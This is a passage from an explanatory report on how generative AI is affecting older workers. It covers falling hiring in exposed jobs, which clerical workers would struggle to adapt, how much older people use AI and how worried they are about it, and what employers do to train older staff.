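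Hiring has fallen across all ages, and among the young it has fallen further in exposed jobs. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* also attributes the decline among workers under 30 to fewer people entering exposed occupations, and finds no increase in the number leaving. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports a Goldman Sachs analysis of people who lost exposed jobs. Those aged 35 and over fared worst, with about five weeks added to their job search. That group includes many people in mid-career, but older workers already took longer than younger ones to find work before generative AI.

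Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Hyman and others (2026) that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated Californians in exposed jobs.

If hiring falls while exits rise, head counts show the loss among young people more clearly than the loss among older workers. The older group may not shrink, because colleagues who turn 55 can make up for the older workers who leave, as at the German plants that installed robots. The group aged 22 to 25 depends much more on new recruits.

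Older clerical workers may have the most to lose. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, estimate that 37.1 million Americans work in jobs highly exposed to AI. About 70 percent of them are in jobs whose workers could, on average, cope well with having to change jobs. Another 6.1 million of them, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, could not, because of limited savings, advanced age, few local opportunities or narrow skills. Women make up 86 percent of this group. The researchers counted advanced age as a disadvantage, so their estimate does not test whether older people adapt less well. But it fits the earlier evidence on the jobs of older women, particularly older Black women, who ranked near the top for routine office work in 2019.

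### Do older workers use AI?

Sanzenbacher points out that AI, like office computers before it, could shorten the careers of people who avoid learning it and lengthen the careers of those who learn it. Older workers use AI less than younger ones, though estimates vary. One survey he cites found that 18 percent of workers aged 50 to 64 used generative AI, and another found that 42 percent of senior decision makers aged 55 and over did. Both shares were well below those for people in their thirties and forties. Malito's *Nearly half of workers 55 and older don't plan on using AI* describes a 2026 University of Phoenix survey in which almost three in ten people aged 55 and over used AI at work, another quarter planned to start within a year, and about half had no plans to use it.

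Some of this reluctance may be reasonable for people who will soon retire. Older workers also seem less worried about AI. In a Federal Reserve survey reported by Moneywise, 14 percent of workers aged 60 and over feared losing their job to AI, compared with 23 percent of those aged 18 to 29 and 24 percent of those aged 30 to 44. Older workers may expect to retire before AI affects them, or may underestimate how quickly it is improving. In an AARP survey, 28 percent of workers aged 55 and over saw AI only as a threat and 18 percent only as an opportunity.

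In January 2026 the Urban Institute and AARP published *AI and Older Workers*, a report on how to prepare older people for AI at work. The two organizations advise workers over 50 to use AI to learn new skills and become more productive, while still drawing on their experience, according to BenefitsPRO's *Older workers urged to embrace AI to extend their careers* (2026). AARP's *Guiding AI Forward* adds that older workers already have the skills that matter most for using AI well, but that stereotypes may lead employers to overlook them when planning training. These conclusions come largely from interviews with business leaders and AI experts, so they do not show that older workers who learn to use AI keep their jobs longer.

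Employers seem to give older workers little special attention. European Union law requires companies that use AI to make sure their staff understand it, and the European Commission publishes examples of how large firms do this. Pizzinelli and Tavares found that by June 2025 only two of these companies had mentioned older or senior staff.

*Concerns and Strategic Responses of Older Workers Navigating Generative AI* (Nayak, Gautam and Varanasi, 2026) reports interviews with 21 professionals in India, with an average age of 57, who had taken up paid work after their main career or were about to. They worried that AI would make their skills irrelevant and put them in competition with younger people. Many decided which tasks to give to AI and which to keep, and marketed the judgement that came with their experience. Some took on kinds of work they would otherwise have avoided as too risky. The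 researchers recruited partly through freelancing websites and asked applicants about the AI tools they used, so the participants were probably more comfortable with AI than most people their age. Losses in this kind of work would be hard to see in the American data, because Brynjolfsson and his co-authors mainly studied full-time employees and Sanzenbacher left out the self-employed.
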